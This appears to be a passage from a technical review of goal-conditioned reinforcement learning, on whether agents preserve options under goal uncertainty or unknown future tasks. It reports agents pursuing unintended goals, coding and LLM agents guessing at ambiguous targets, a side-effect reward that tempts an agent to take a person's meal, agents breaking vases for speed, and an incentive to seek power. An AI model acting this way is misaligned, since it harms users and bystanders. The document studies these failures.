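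Ordinary training can teach an agent to hedge if the goal descriptions are sometimes ambiguous, because the agent then loses reward whenever it acts on the wrong interpretation. The Adaptive Agent learned to deal with hidden rules by training on tasks that had them. Hedging is much harder to learn if the agent can read every goal perfectly during training and its reading becomes unreliable only afterwards.

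### Uncertainty that training never showed

*Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this problem with a robot zookeeper that must find the otters in an unfamiliar zoo. It can look through the windows of each enclosure, which works 95 per cent of the time, or follow a hand-drawn map. In the training zoos, the robot can learn to read every map perfectly, so the best policy is to go straight to the enclosure on the map. But if it reads fewer than 95 per cent of new maps correctly, it would do better to look through the windows. This is the hub example with 0.95 in place of 0.7, and with p = 1 for every map seen in training.

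Strictly speaking, nothing in the new zoo is hidden, since the map shows where the otters are. But many ways of reading maps would fit the robot's limited training, and each would put the otters in a different place. From the robot's point of view, it could be in any of several environments. If P(M | D) is the probability of environment M given the training data D, and J_M(π) is the return of policy π in M, the policy's expected return after training is:

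E_{M ~ P(M | D)} [ J_M(π) ]

The agent would have the same expected return if someone secretly drew an environment from P(M | D) at the start of each episode. Ghosh and colleagues call this equivalent problem the epistemic POMDP. In a POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, the agent can't observe everything that matters. This one is "epistemic" because the cause is the agent's own lack of knowledge. The equivalence assumes that the agent's probabilities before training were appropriate.

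An agent that is unsure what its goal or instruction means must choose one policy for all the environments that fit its training, just as an unconditioned agent must choose one for all its goals. A goal input therefore removes the need to average over goals only to the extent that the agent can interpret the input.

Standard training optimizes a policy for the training environments. Ghosh and colleagues prove that the best policy for those environments can do arbitrarily badly compared with the best policy for the epistemic POMDP. They also prove that the best policy for the epistemic POMDP may take actions that are suboptimal in every environment the agent might be in. Going to the hub is such an action, because whichever prize is valuable, its own door is better than the hub. An agent that does what is best in the likeliest environment will therefore never go to the hub.

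An experiment with pictures of clothing demonstrated part of the problem. The agent had to name the item in a picture, losing a point for each wrong answer, and the episode continued until it was right. An agent trained with DQN, a standard algorithm, gave the same answer to a picture at every step, so if its first answer to a new picture was wrong, it repeated the mistake. Two other versions were tested, one that guessed randomly after one mistake and one that worked through the labels in order of confidence. All three did equally well on the training pictures, but these two did better than the DQN agent on new ones.

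This shows that standard training can fail to teach an agent to respond to its own uncertainty, but in this task the agent could still try other answers after a wrong one. If the choices were four one-way doors, it couldn't. It would have to act on its uncertainty before making a mistake, which is harder than noticing a mistake afterwards.

Ghosh and colleagues also proposed LEEP, a method that trains several policies on overlapping samples of the training levels and penalises each one for departing too far from a combined policy. The combined policy gives weight to any action that at least one of them favours, so it should commit less strongly to a single action when the training levels leave the right one unclear. They tested LEEP on four video games with 200 training levels each. On new levels, it scored higher than a standard method in three games and about the same in the fourth. These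 scores are good evidence that allowing for uncertainty helps an agent in unfamiliar levels. They don't show that the agents kept more outcomes reachable, since a policy can give weight to several actions and still take one that can't be undone.

### Confident pursuit of the wrong goal

An agent that doesn't allow for its uncertainty may skilfully pursue the wrong goal rather than behave erratically, as the CoinRun agent did when it ran past the coin to the end of the level. In this kind of failure, called goal misgeneralisation, an agent earns little reward in a new environment because it competently pursues an unintended goal. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) gave the first experimental demonstrations of it.

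An agent unsure whether its goal was the coin or the end of the level would have had good reason to touch any coin close to its path. The trained agent's behaviour looks much more like confidence than hedging. Placing the coin at random in just 2 per cent of training levels greatly reduced the problem. But the agent could learn from those levels which goal was correct, so its improvement doesn't mean it had learned to hedge.

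In another experiment, an agent trained to find cheese that was always in the top right corner of a maze still went to that corner when the cheese was later put somewhere else. Agents trained with the cheese placed at random within a larger region around the corner also relied on location until the region was quite large, even though going to the corner no longer always led to the cheese. Evidence against a mistaken goal may therefore have to be fairly common in training before it changes what the agent does.

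A third test gave the agent a choice between two readings of its goal. Langosco and colleagues trained the agent to reach a yellow line, then put it in mazes with a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem 89 per cent of the time, so it usually followed colour rather than shape. Like the agent in the hub example that never learns which prize is valuable, this one could only pick an object, because nothing in the maze showed which was correct. We therefore can't tell from this test how an agent would behave if it could check.

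In the keys-and-chests experiment that Thorstad discusses, the training levels had twice as many chests as keys. Taking every key was therefore always a good rule during training, which is enough to explain why the agent kept collecting keys it didn't need.

These agents never received a goal as input, and neither did those in a much larger study, *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026). Brown and Young trained 108 agents to reach an object of a particular colour and shape in a small maze, then gave most of them a second stage of training with a different object. They then tested each agent on 276 pairs of objects, including colours and shapes it had never seen, with 100 episodes per pair.

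Nothing in training determined what the agents should do with these pairs, but their choices were fairly consistent. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, based on three quarters of the pairs. In about 90 per cent of the remaining pairs, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often. Shape usually mattered more than colour. Agents trained in two stages still favoured features of their first goal, even when the second goal didn't share them.

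If the same is true of goal-conditioned agents, an agent given an unfamiliar goal may fall back on one that training favoured. But consistent choices don't necessarily reflect confidence. The 90 per cent figure counts how often the scores predicted the more popular object, whether the agent chose that object 55 or 100 per cent of the time. The mazes also had no equivalent of the sign, so the agents had nothing to gain by waiting to choose.

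### Robots that ignore their instructions

Instruction-conditioned robots are a more direct test, because an experimenter can change the instruction and leave everything else the same. Many recent robot policies are vision-language-action models, networks that take camera images and a written instruction and produce movements. Researchers often test them on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks in which a robot arm moves objects or operates things such as a stove.

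*LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) replaced the instruction "Pick up the salad dressing and place it in the basket" with strings such as "xxx". The robot still picked up the salad dressing, with almost the same movements. When the researchers restored the instruction but removed the bottle, the robot reached for the place where the bottle usually stood. When they put alphabet soup there instead, it picked up the soup.

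*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that the model OpenVLA-OFT did about as well on one group of tasks with a blank instruction as with the correct one. When the instruction was changed to name a different object in the same scene, success dropped almost to zero, and the robot still tended to fetch the original object.

This behaviour is generic, but it doesn't preserve options. The robot neglects the goal and immediately carries out one particular task, without waiting for more information or keeping the other objects available.

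The likely cause is that the robot didn't need the instruction in training. If each arrangement of objects always comes with the same task, the images already identify the task, and a policy that ignores its goal input can get as much reward as one that uses it. When an experimenter swaps the instruction, the robot may still be acting on the images, which were a completely reliable cue until then, even though it appears uncertain about its goal.

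Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, compared groups of LIBERO tasks that differ in how much the images reveal. In LIBERO-Goal, ten tasks share one scene, so only the instruction identifies the task. In LIBERO-Object, the arrangement of objects identifies it. The researchers gave two models an instruction that belonged to a different task but was possible in the same scene:

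| Model | LIBERO-Goal: followed the new instruction | LIBERO-Object: followed the new instruction |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97% | 0–1% |
| π0.5 | 97% | 28% |

So it would be wrong to conclude that these models can't follow instructions. *Stable Language Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports a similar contrast for π0, an earlier relative of π0.5. When the only instruction was a generic command such as "do something", π0 succeeded 43.4 per cent of the time on LIBERO-Object but just 2.2 per cent of the time on LIBERO-Goal.

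In the other LIBERO-Object episodes, π0.5 completed the scene's usual task 30 per cent of the time and neither task 42 per cent of the time. The failures to complete either task look more like interference between the instruction and the layout than hesitation between two goals, because an agent that keeps two goals within reach should normally go on to complete one.

Xie and Alanwar also gave the robots gibberish instructions in LIBERO-Goal, where the scene doesn't identify the task, so the goal was uncertain. OpenVLA-OFT carried out one default task, such as turning on the stove, and π0.5 also fell back on a default. Neither model hedged, but choosing a task immediately was reasonable because the robot had no way to find out which of the ten was correct. A test of option-keeping would have to let the robot learn the real instruction later in the episode and make some of its early actions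 hard to reverse.

Training data doesn't fully explain which cue a network uses. When Xie and Alanwar retrained a model on images that each contained a coloured square identifying the task, it kept following the instruction and didn't learn to use the square. They think this happened because the model could already do the tasks using the instruction. The choice of cue therefore seems to depend on what the network has learned before, as well as on which cues are enough to identify the task.

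Agents fail more often when instructions are unfamiliar. In *LangGap*, Hou and Zhao (2026) wrote 59 new tasks for existing LIBERO scenes. π0.5 succeeded in 93.8 per cent of episodes on the original tasks and 21.4 per cent on the new ones. It failed in all 260 episodes where the instruction named a new place to put an object. π0.5 probably did so much better in Xie and Alanwar's LIBERO-Goal test because their instructions had already been used with that scene in training.

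Further training only partly helped the model in Hou and Zhao's experiments. Training on a single new task raised its success rate on that task from 3.75 to 90 per cent, perhaps through memorisation. A model trained on five new tasks and one original task reached 28 per cent on the new ones, but this fell to 4 per cent when the training included all 40 original tasks. The added original tasks mostly matched what the model already did in those scenes, so training on them did little to make it use the instruction.

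### Do language-model agents ask what they should do?

An agent that works with a person can ask what an instruction means. Like going to the hub to read the sign, asking takes time but can settle which goal is correct. Asking gathers information, and it also preserves options if the agent waits for the answer before doing anything hard to reverse.

Whether an agent asks for clarification when its instruction is ambiguous or incomplete depends heavily on its harness, the software that manages the model's tools and the information it receives. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five language models in four harnesses on 48 computer tasks, such as setting access permissions for a directory. Each task had a complete version and six others in which the goal, the context or the constraints were either ambiguous or missing. Across these six versions, agents asked for clarification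 in 8.5 to 10.7 per cent of runs in three of the harnesses and 26.6 per cent in the fourth.

Agents completed the task and obeyed its constraints in 76.5 per cent of runs with full instructions, but in only 12.5 per cent when the goal was missing. Part of the drop came from runs in which the agent stopped to ask a question and nobody replied. Huang and colleagues estimated that success with a missing goal would rise to 36.6 per cent if these questions were answered, assuming that each of these runs would then match the same system's average result with full instructions.

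Leaving out a constraint had a different effect. Agents completed the work in 77.5 per cent of runs and complied with the omitted rule in only 4.7 per cent, and no run did both. The agents never received the rule, so it would be unfair to call this neglect. An instruction that omits a rule can look complete, so an agent may not realise there is anything to ask about, and in the hub example it would act as if p were 1.

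How bad a mistake could be should also affect whether an agent asks. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) used 69 families of tasks in managing software systems, and varied how clearly instructions identified the target of an action and how far the damage from a mistake might spread. Ambiguity about the target was the main source of actions on the wrong target, while cues about how far the damage could spread had only a weak effect. An agent that followed the threshold in the hub example would become noticeably more cautious as the consequences of choosing a wrong door got worse.

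*Coding Agents Are Guessing* counts clarification separately from refusal and from putting off the action. This distinction is useful for studying option-preserving behaviour because an agent that refuses leaves every outcome reachable but doesn't try to learn which one the user wants.

An agent can also ask too late. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, gave agents incomplete instructions and supplied the missing information at set points during their work. They argue that the value of an answer at time t has an upper limit:

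VOI(t) ≤ VOI(0) · (1 − C(t))

Here VOI is the value of the missing information, and C(t) is the share of the agent's actions so far that depended on it. If half of those actions depended on a guess about the goal, an answer is worth at most half as much as it would have been at the start.

In one set of tasks, agents with an unclear goal had a 40 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts. This rose to 78 per cent if they received the missing information 10 per cent of the way through, which was almost as good as having it from the beginning. If the information came 30 per cent of the way through, the chance was 50 per cent, and by 70 per cent of the way through it no longer helped. Other kinds of information stayed useful for longer, and agents could still benefit from learning which data to use until about halfway through. The samples were small.

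Gulati and colleagues then let three models, all since superseded, decide when to ask a simulated user. GPT-5.2 asked in 52 per cent of its sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23 per cent and Gemini 3 Flash in none. On average, GPT-5.2 asked its first question 43 per cent of the way through, and Claude asked its first 50 per cent of the way through. These agents were gathering information, but if they were unsure about the goal, they had usually gone too far for the answer to help much. An agent that was keeping its options open would have asked earlier, or put off the steps that depended on the answer.

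## Does an unknown next task make it worth keeping options open now?

An agent that asks before doing something irreversible is guarding against a mistake about its current goal. An agent that understands its current goal perfectly may still be given another one afterwards. The separability argument set this possibility aside, but a delivery robot that doesn't know where its next parcel will go may have a reason to fetch the master key now.

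### The value of the state left behind

Let s′ be the state in which the agent finishes its current task, q the probability that another task follows, and P(g′) the probability that the next goal is g′. The agent should choose the policy π that maximises

E [ R_g(π) + q Σ_g′ P(g′) V_g′(s′) ]

where R_g(π) is the reward for the current goal and V_g′(s′) is the most the agent can expect to earn on goal g′ if it starts from s′. Talukder, Phillips and Stein (2026), in *Courteous Anticipation*, use a sum of this kind, with costs in place of rewards, to plan for robots that receive one task at a time.

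Telling the agent g determines only the first term. Apart from some rescaling, the second term is the power of s′, averaged over the possible next goals. An agent that expects another, unknown goal therefore has a reason to seek power that an agent with a single known goal lacks, and this reason gets stronger as q increases.

In the hub example, suppose the agent still can't go back through any of the four doors, but if it uses the hub, it can return there after collecting a prize. It knows which prize is valuable now. With probability q, a second task follows, and any of the four prizes is equally likely to be the valuable one. If the agent took the right door, it succeeds at the second task only if the same prize is valuable again. If it used the hub, it can reach whichever prize it needs, with the usual delay. Ignoring any discount for the second task coming later, the two choices are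 worth:

- Right door: 1 + 0.25q
- Hub: 0.7 + 0.7q

The hub is better when q is more than two thirds. In general, with n prizes and a delay that multiplies each payoff by d, the hub is better when

q > (1 − d) / (d − 1/n)

provided d is greater than 1/n. If the delay costs only 10 per cent, a second task with a probability of 0.16 is enough to justify the hub. If d is below 0.625, the door is better even when a second task is certain. With a hundred prizes and the original delay, the threshold drops from 0.67 to 0.43, so a wider range of possible goals now makes flexibility more valuable to an agent that knows its current goal. A longer series of tasks has a similar effect. If each task has the same probability q of leading to another, the hub is better with four prizes when q is above 0.4.

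An agent that knows its next goal may also take the hub. If it knows that the second task will require a different prize, the door is worth 1 and the hub is better when q is above 3/7. But this agent needs only two of the prizes, and would do just as well if a wall closed off the others. It is planning for a particular goal, which can look like keeping options open in general.

How much the second term matters depends on the tasks. Talukder and colleagues simulated a restaurant in which the robots' surroundings stayed as they had left them. When a robot worked alone, considering the expected cost of its next task reduced its average cost per task by 10.5 per cent for a cook, 4.8 per cent for a server and 1 per cent for a cleaner. When all three worked together and also considered each other's future tasks, the reduction was 20.5 per cent.

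*Anticipatory Planning* (2023) gives a simple example with coloured blocks and regions. A planner without foresight put a spare block in the blue region during its first task, then had to move it again because the second task needed that region. A planner with foresight put the block somewhere else, which took slightly more work at first. In both studies, the researchers built foresight into the planner, so the results show how much work foresight saves, but not whether an agent would learn it from a series of tasks.

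### Why resets remove the incentive

Most training programs reset the environment after each task. The next task starts from the same state, or from a state drawn from the same distribution, whatever the agent did before. The second term in the objective becomes a constant, so the agent can ignore it. In the hub example, a reset would put the agent back in front of all four doors, so the right door would be worth 0.3 more than the hub for any value of q.

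DeepMind's XLand agents and Adaptive Agent trained with resets, so they never had to live with what an earlier task left behind.

One task can affect the next in continuing environments, in long sessions with a user, or when files stay on a disk. But an agent learns to keep its options open only if training also credits its actions for later rewards. A coding agent trained on separate tasks, each with a fresh copy of some software, has no incentive to make its code easy to extend, even if a company later uses the agent on the same software for months.

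### Rewarding an agent for what it could still do

Designers can reward an agent for staying able to do possible future tasks, so that it keeps options open even if no other task ever follows. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) did this in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* to discourage unnecessary damage, such as breaking a vase on the way across a room. They reason that this damage matters because we may later want the agent to do something else in the same place, such as putting flowers in the vase.

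When the agent finishes its task in state s, it receives an extra reward:

r_aux(s) = β Σᵢ F(i) E[ γ^Nᵢ(s) ]

Here F(i) is the probability of future task i, Nᵢ(s) is the number of steps the agent would need to complete it from state s, and β sets how much future tasks matter. The agent also receives 1 − γ times this reward at each earlier step. Krakovna and colleagues made every state an equally likely future goal and used the highest β that still let the agent do its current task.

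This reward can encourage the agent to interfere with other people. If someone is eating a meal, the food will soon be unavailable for any future task, so the agent gains by taking it away. To prevent this, Krakovna and colleagues compare the agent with an imaginary one that has followed a baseline policy, such as doing nothing, since the start of the episode. In the formula, Nᵢ becomes the larger of the two agents' distances from the goal. The imaginary agent can't reach a goal that requires the food, because the person has already eaten it, so the real agent gains nothing by taking the food away.

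They prove that this removes the incentive to interfere when the environment has no randomness. But the method needs a suitable baseline, and they leave open how to choose one. The starting point of the comparison also matters. Suppose the agent opens the front door to go to the shop, and the wind will knock over a vase if the door stays open. If the comparison starts from the previous step, the door is already open and the broken vase counts as the normal outcome. If it starts from the beginning of the episode, when the door was still closed, the agent has a reason to close the door behind it.

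Krakovna and colleagues tested the method in small grid worlds. In one, the agent could take a sushi dish off a conveyor belt before a person ate it. In the others, the fastest route to the goal broke a vase or pushed boxes into places from which the agent couldn't recover them. The table gives the average number of interferences or side effects per episode:

| Extra reward | Sushi | Vase | One box | Two boxes and two coins |
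|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| For being able to return to the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| For future tasks, without a baseline | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| For future tasks, with a baseline | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The agents with no extra reward behaved as the separability argument predicts. They had one goal, learned the best policy for it, and destroyed other options whenever that was faster. Agents given the future-task reward took a longer route around a vase that had nothing to do with their goal. This is option-preserving behaviour in an agent pursuing a fixed goal, but it appeared because the designers rewarded it. The agents never had to do any of the hypothetical future tasks.

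Rewarding the ability to return to the start worked only for the vase. In the box world, the agent couldn't return to its starting state whichever way it pushed the box, so it lost the extra reward either way and had no reason to choose the less damaging direction. Krakovna and colleagues also explain why penalising a loss of empowerment could miss some damage. An agent that broke a vase but saved a dish of sushi might have as much influence over its surroundings as before, even though it could no longer do tasks involving the vase.

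These results come from exact calculations, which are feasible only in very small worlds. When a neural network estimated the values of future tasks instead, the agent with a baseline caused 0.12 side effects per episode in the vase world and 0.53 with two boxes. With three boxes, where the exact method ran out of memory, the agent caused 1.04, compared with 3 for an agent with no extra reward.

### Seeing the next two goals

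A series of real tasks could have a similar effect without any extra reward. In *A tale of two goals*, Serris, Doncieux and Sigaud (2026) studied agents that reach a distant goal through several nearer ones. Each goal specifies only part of the agent's state, usually its position, so the agent can reach it in several ways. Some of these make the next goal impossible to reach. For example, a car that can't slow down may pass through the right point in a corridor but be facing the wrong way to make the next turn.

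Serris and colleagues compared three kinds of agent. One saw only the final goal, another saw only the current intermediate goal, and a third saw the current goal and the next one. They trained each kind 50 times in each of four simulated environments and measured how often it reached the final goal:

| Environment | Final goal only | Current goal only | Current and next goals |
|---|---|---|---|
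| Car in a corridor | 86% | 20% | 100% |
| Ball in a maze | 2% | 98% | 100% |
| Cart balancing a pole | 93% | 99% | 99% |
| Walking humanoid | 0% | 0% | 46% |

The agents that saw only the current goal hit walls in the corridor, and the humanoid lost its balance after reaching its first goal with too wide a step. In the maze, agents that saw only the current goal nearly always succeeded but took an average of 510 steps, compared with 335 for agents that saw two goals, because they arrived at turns too fast and bounced off the walls. In the cart environment, however, they needed less than half as much training as agents that saw two goals to reach a 99 per cent success rate.

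According to Serris and colleagues, agents that saw only the current goal failed partly because their value function didn't count anything after that goal. It therefore rated any quick way of reaching the goal as highly as any other, even if it made the next goal unreachable. The agents that saw two goals were also rewarded for reaching both, so the experiment can't separate the effect of knowing the next goal from the effect of being rewarded for it.

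Since the next goal was known, these agents were planning ahead rather than keeping their options open. If the next turn is left, the car should prepare for it even if this makes a right turn impossible. A test of option-keeping would hide the next goal until the car reached the current one, but still reward it for reaching both. The car should then approach the junction so that it can turn either way, even if this takes slightly longer.

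The agents performed worse when they looked further ahead. The humanoid's success rate fell from 46 per cent with two goals to 18 per cent with three or four, and to zero when it saw the current and final goals. In the corridor, the networks' value estimates became less accurate as they covered more goals. Serris and colleagues think training had passed back rewards from only the first few goals, though they say other factors may have contributed. If this is common, an agent trained on a long series of tasks may learn to prepare for little beyond the next task or two.

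### Learning without resets

Some researchers train robots without resetting the environment, because resets take people's time. *Leave no Trace* (2017) trained a separate policy to bring the robot back to a safe state. If this policy failed several times in a row, the method treated the robot as stuck and called for an outside reset. A stuck robot learned nothing until it was reset. *When to Ask for Help* (2022) dropped the usual assumption that an agent can always get from any state to any other. For example, a robot arm that pushes an object out of its reach can't make any more progress.

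In one simulated task in *REVERSAL-BENCH* (Shaik and Venkataraman, 2026), a robot arm moved objects around a table while the researchers put the targets closer and closer to the edge. The share of test runs that ended with an object out of reach rose from 10 to 95 per cent without resets, but stayed at zero with them. The researchers then added a shelf below the edge, within the arm's reach. Objects left the table just as often, but the arm could always recover them, so the earlier failures were due to irreversibility and not to the difficulty of the task.

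Even a small risk of getting trapped adds up in a world that never resets. If each step has a probability ε of trapping the agent, its chance of still being free after t steps is (1 − ε)ᵗ. When ε is one in a thousand, that chance is 37 per cent after 1,000 steps and less than 0.01 per cent after 10,000.

An agent in a persistent world has a strong incentive to avoid traps but little chance to learn how, because it may not recover from its first serious mistake. An agent that trains with resets can fall into the same trap thousands of times and learn to recognise it, but it loses at most the rest of an episode each time. A persistent world is therefore not enough by itself to make agents protect their options. These experiments also don't isolate the value of future tasks, since an agent that gets trapped usually fails at its current task too.

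Shaik and Venkataraman also added an explicit safety layer, which estimates whether the agent will be able to return to its starting states and takes control if the estimate is too low. In a navigation task with a small trap, it reduced the share of trapped agents from 63 per cent to zero and doubled the success rate to 50 per cent. With a much larger trap, it made almost no difference. A version with perfect information about which states were recoverable kept the agent's options open by avoiding even the largest traps, but the agent never reached its goal.

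### Software that outlasts the task

Coding agents often work on software they have already changed. In *SlopCodeBench*, Orlanski, Roy and colleagues (2026) gave agents 36 programming problems whose requirements arrived in stages. In one, the agent writes a program that searches Python files, and only later learns that the program must handle other languages. Like the hub, a flexible design takes more work at first but makes several later requests easier.

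The agents mostly didn't produce such designs. In 77 per cent of runs, a growing share of the code's complexity ended up in functions that were already complex, compared with 53 per cent of the human-run software projects that Orlanski and colleagues examined. The best model, GPT-5.5, which OpenAI has since replaced, passed every test at only 14.8 per cent of the stages. Telling agents to avoid bad coding habits made their code cleaner at the start but generally didn't stop it from getting worse. But the agents never attempted the later stages from well-designed code, so it isn't clear how much of their trouble came from their earlier choices.

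*Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) made that comparison with sequences of three tasks from real software projects. Agents attempted each later task twice, once starting from the human developers' code and once from their own. Their success rate was 5.6 percentage points lower when they started from their own code. The gap was 14 points when the tests for earlier tasks also had to pass.

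The gap arose mainly because the agents had got earlier tasks wrong and rarely repaired the mistakes later. It disappeared when their earlier code passed all its tests, so hard-to-extend code doesn't seem to explain it. Getting the current task wrong is a failure of competence, and is weak evidence of whether the agents gave up future options to finish faster. The changes were also small, typically 17 lines in the developers' versions, and each sequence had only three tasks. Orlanski and colleagues' agents built whole programs over as many as eight stages, so an early design had much more opportunity to help or hinder later work.

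## Can one network serving many goals keep a shared default behaviour?

Even if an agent will get no further tasks, the goals it isn't pursuing may still affect its behaviour, because it uses one network for all of them. The separability argument assumes that the agent can change its behaviour for one goal without changing its behaviour for the others. But when goals share weights, training a delivery robot to reach office 14 can also change its route to office 3.

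Let V₁(θ) and V₂(θ) be the expected rewards on two goals. A small training step for the first goal moves the weights by ε∇V₁, where the gradient ∇V₁ points in the direction that increases V₁ fastest. The effect on the second goal is roughly

V₂(θ + ε∇V₁) − V₂(θ) ≈ ε ∇V₁ · ∇V₂

If this product is positive, training on one goal helps with the other. If it is negative, the goals interfere, and a network too small to represent the best policy for each may have to compromise. But a compromise does not necessarily keep options open, as the consolation prize in the hub example showed.

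### A price on using the goal

Some researchers have given agents an explicit reason to behave alike across goals. Goyal, Islam and colleagues (2019), in *InfoBot*, trained agents to maximise

E[reward] − β I(A; G | S)

The second term is the mutual information between actions and goals, which is how much an observer who already sees the state would learn about the goal from the agent's action. It is zero if the agent does the same thing for every goal. If four equally likely goals lead to four different actions, it is ln 4, or about 1.39 nats (units of information based on natural logarithms). Each nat lowers the objective by β.

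Goyal and colleagues wanted policies that would carry over to new environments. Another motivation, given in *Information asymmetry in KL-regularized RL* (Galashov, Jayakumar and colleagues, 2019), is that an agent with limited internal computation has to restrict how much information it uses to choose actions.

The same cost can be written as a distance from a default policy π₀:

I(A; G | S) = E[ KL( π(·|s,g) ‖ π₀(·|s) ) ], with π₀(a|s) = Σ_g p(g|s) π(a|s,g)

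The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of ln(π/π₀) over the agent's actions, where π is the policy for a given goal and π₀ is the default policy. It grows as the two policies differ more. The default is the average of the goal-specific policies, or what an observer who didn't know the goal would expect the agent to do. Goyal and colleagues weight the policies by the overall probability of each goal, while Galashov and colleagues weight them by how often each policy brings the agent to a given state.

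To find the best policy, first hold the default fixed. For each state and goal, the agent chooses action probabilities that maximise

Σ_a π(a|s,g) [ Q(s,a,g) − β ln( π(a|s,g) / π₀(a|s) ) ]

where Q is the expected reward after taking action a, minus any later information costs. The probabilities must add up to 1, so at the maximum Q − β ln(π/π₀) has the same value for every action the agent might take. Rearranging gives

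π(a|s,g) ∝ π₀(a|s) · exp( Q(s,a,g) / β )

If we instead hold the goal-specific policies fixed, the default that minimises the total penalty is their average. The best solution must therefore satisfy both conditions at once.

Teh, Bapst and colleagues (2017) point out in *Distral* that the problem still splits into one problem per goal if the default is fixed. But the default depends on all the goals. If the robot changes its route to office 3, the default changes, and so does the penalty on its route to office 14. The agent's behaviour for one goal therefore depends, through the default, on an average over all goals, even though the agent knows its goal perfectly. As β approaches zero, the agent takes the best action for its goal. When β is very large, it ignores the goal and behaves like an unconditioned agent.

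### The hub with a price on goal information

In the original hub example, an agent that always takes the correct door uses ln 4 nats of goal information. If β is 0.3, the penalty for this is 0.42, which leaves 0.58. The agent can do slightly better by accepting some mistakes. With a default that gives each door an equal chance, the formula for π gives the correct door a probability of 0.90, which uses less information and leaves 0.61.

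Suppose the hub again has a sign showing which prize is valuable. Under this objective, the agent incurs no penalty for reading the sign. I(A; G | S) measures only what actions reveal about the goal beyond what the state reveals, and the state already reveals the goal once the agent can see the sign. The agent can go to the hub whatever its goal is, follow the sign and keep the full 0.7.

| Policy when β is 0.3 | Reward | Information cost | Net |
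|---|---|---|---|
| Always take the right door | 1 | 0.42 | 0.58 |
| Take the right door 90 per cent of the time | 0.90 | 0.29 | 0.61 |
| Go to the hub and read the goal for free | 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Go to the hub and pay the same price there | 0.7 | 0.42 | 0.28 |

The agent should therefore walk to the hub to read information it already receives as input. The hub is the better choice when β exceeds about 0.22, whether or not the agent's policy allows mistakes at the doors.

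In the last row there is no sign, so the agent has to use its goal input in the hub instead, with the same information penalty. The door is then the better choice at any β. Galashov and colleagues discount later information penalties in the same way as later rewards, but the door is still better. Their discounting multiplies both the hub's reward and its penalty by 0.7, which gives the hub a net value of 0.41.

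Penalising an agent for using goal information gives it a reason to keep its options open only if that information becomes easier to use later, while the agent can still act on it. A delivery robot might be in this position if its network made poor use of the input "office 14" in the lobby but could easily match it to the number on a door. If using the goal is equally hard everywhere, the robot has no reason to postpone the choice.

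### What the learned defaults looked like

Distral, a method by Teh and colleagues, trains a policy for each task and a shared policy that imitates them all. It penalises each task's policy for departing from the shared one. In one experiment, the agent had to reach randomly placed goals in two rooms joined by a corridor. The shared policy learned to keep moving through the corridor in whichever direction the agent was already going.

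This default was useful because an agent that enters the corridor is usually going to the other room. The shared policy had access to the agent's previous action, which revealed something about the goal, much as the sign in the hub does. But the default moved the agent past a place where it could have turned back, and was unrelated to keeping both rooms within reach.

The method worked best when the tasks were similar. In a set of eight 3D mazes, it learned faster and scored higher than the standard methods it was compared with. In eight games of laser tag, which differed much more, it did not significantly beat agents trained separately on each game.

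Galashov and colleagues' default behaviours were equally ordinary. They hid the goal from the default policy so that it had to learn behaviour useful for many goals. Their examples include a simulated humanoid, which has to walk wherever it is going, and a maze agent, which mostly moves forward and occasionally turns.

Goyal and colleagues trained agents in small mazes and tested them in larger ones. In mazes made of a chain of rooms, the agent learned to follow the walls. In another type of maze, where it had to find an object in one of nine rooms, it went straight from doorway to doorway through the middle of each room. From there it could see the whole room and check whether the object was in it. The table shows how often it succeeded in this second type:

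| Agent | Larger rooms | Largest rooms |
|---|---|---|
| Standard goal-conditioned agent | 56% | 36% |
| Same network as InfoBot, β = 0 | 44% | 24% |
| InfoBot | 81% | 61% |

The middle row shows the improvement came from the information penalty, not the network's design. Both habits were good ways to search for a goal, but neither preserved an option the agent might otherwise have lost, because it could walk back from anywhere in these mazes.

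Goyal and colleagues also looked for the places where the agent departed from its default, which they call decision states. In a T-shaped maze with a goal at each end of the crossbar, the agent walks up the stem whatever its goal is, and needs the goal only at the junction. The penalty therefore applies where the agent has to choose. Training under this penalty favours states that bring high reward and need little goal information, which gives the agent a reason to avoid junctions unless it can choose there with little information about the goal.

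They then trained new agents with the opposite incentive, a bonus for visiting decision states. In mazes with five rooms, these agents reached the goal 85 per cent of the time, compared with 54 per cent for agents using curiosity-based exploration. Such a bonus draws an agent towards places with several ways forward, but it shrank with each return to the same place, so it encouraged exploration rather than a lasting preference for having options.

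### Interference when goal information is free

The agents in these experiments had shared defaults because their designers rewarded them for having them. Most networks have no such term in their objective, though interference between tasks might have a similar effect. Teh and colleagues found that when they used a single network for all the mazes, some runs learned well, while others learned little or got worse after a good start. They attributed this to interference.

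A more recent paper, *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists* (2026), suggests that this depends on the training method. When language models learn several tasks through reinforcement learning, the gradients for different tasks are nearly at right angles, so the product ∇V₁ · ∇V₂ is close to zero and training on one task has little immediate effect on another. The tasks interfere much more under supervised fine-tuning, where the model learns to reproduce example answers. If this also holds for other goal-conditioned agents, reinforcement learning puts only weak pressure on them to compromise.

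A network that seems too small to serve several tasks may only lack information about which task it faces. *Shared Actors Need Not Share Critics* (2026) examines what happens when several environments share one critic, the network that estimates value during training. On a simulated walking robot, a shared critic stopped improving even when it was made about five times larger. Versions that could fit separate values for each environment did much better, as the separability argument predicts, because a critic that receives the environment's identity no longer has to average across environments. However, giving every environment a completely separate critic made learning much slower, so sharing was still useful.

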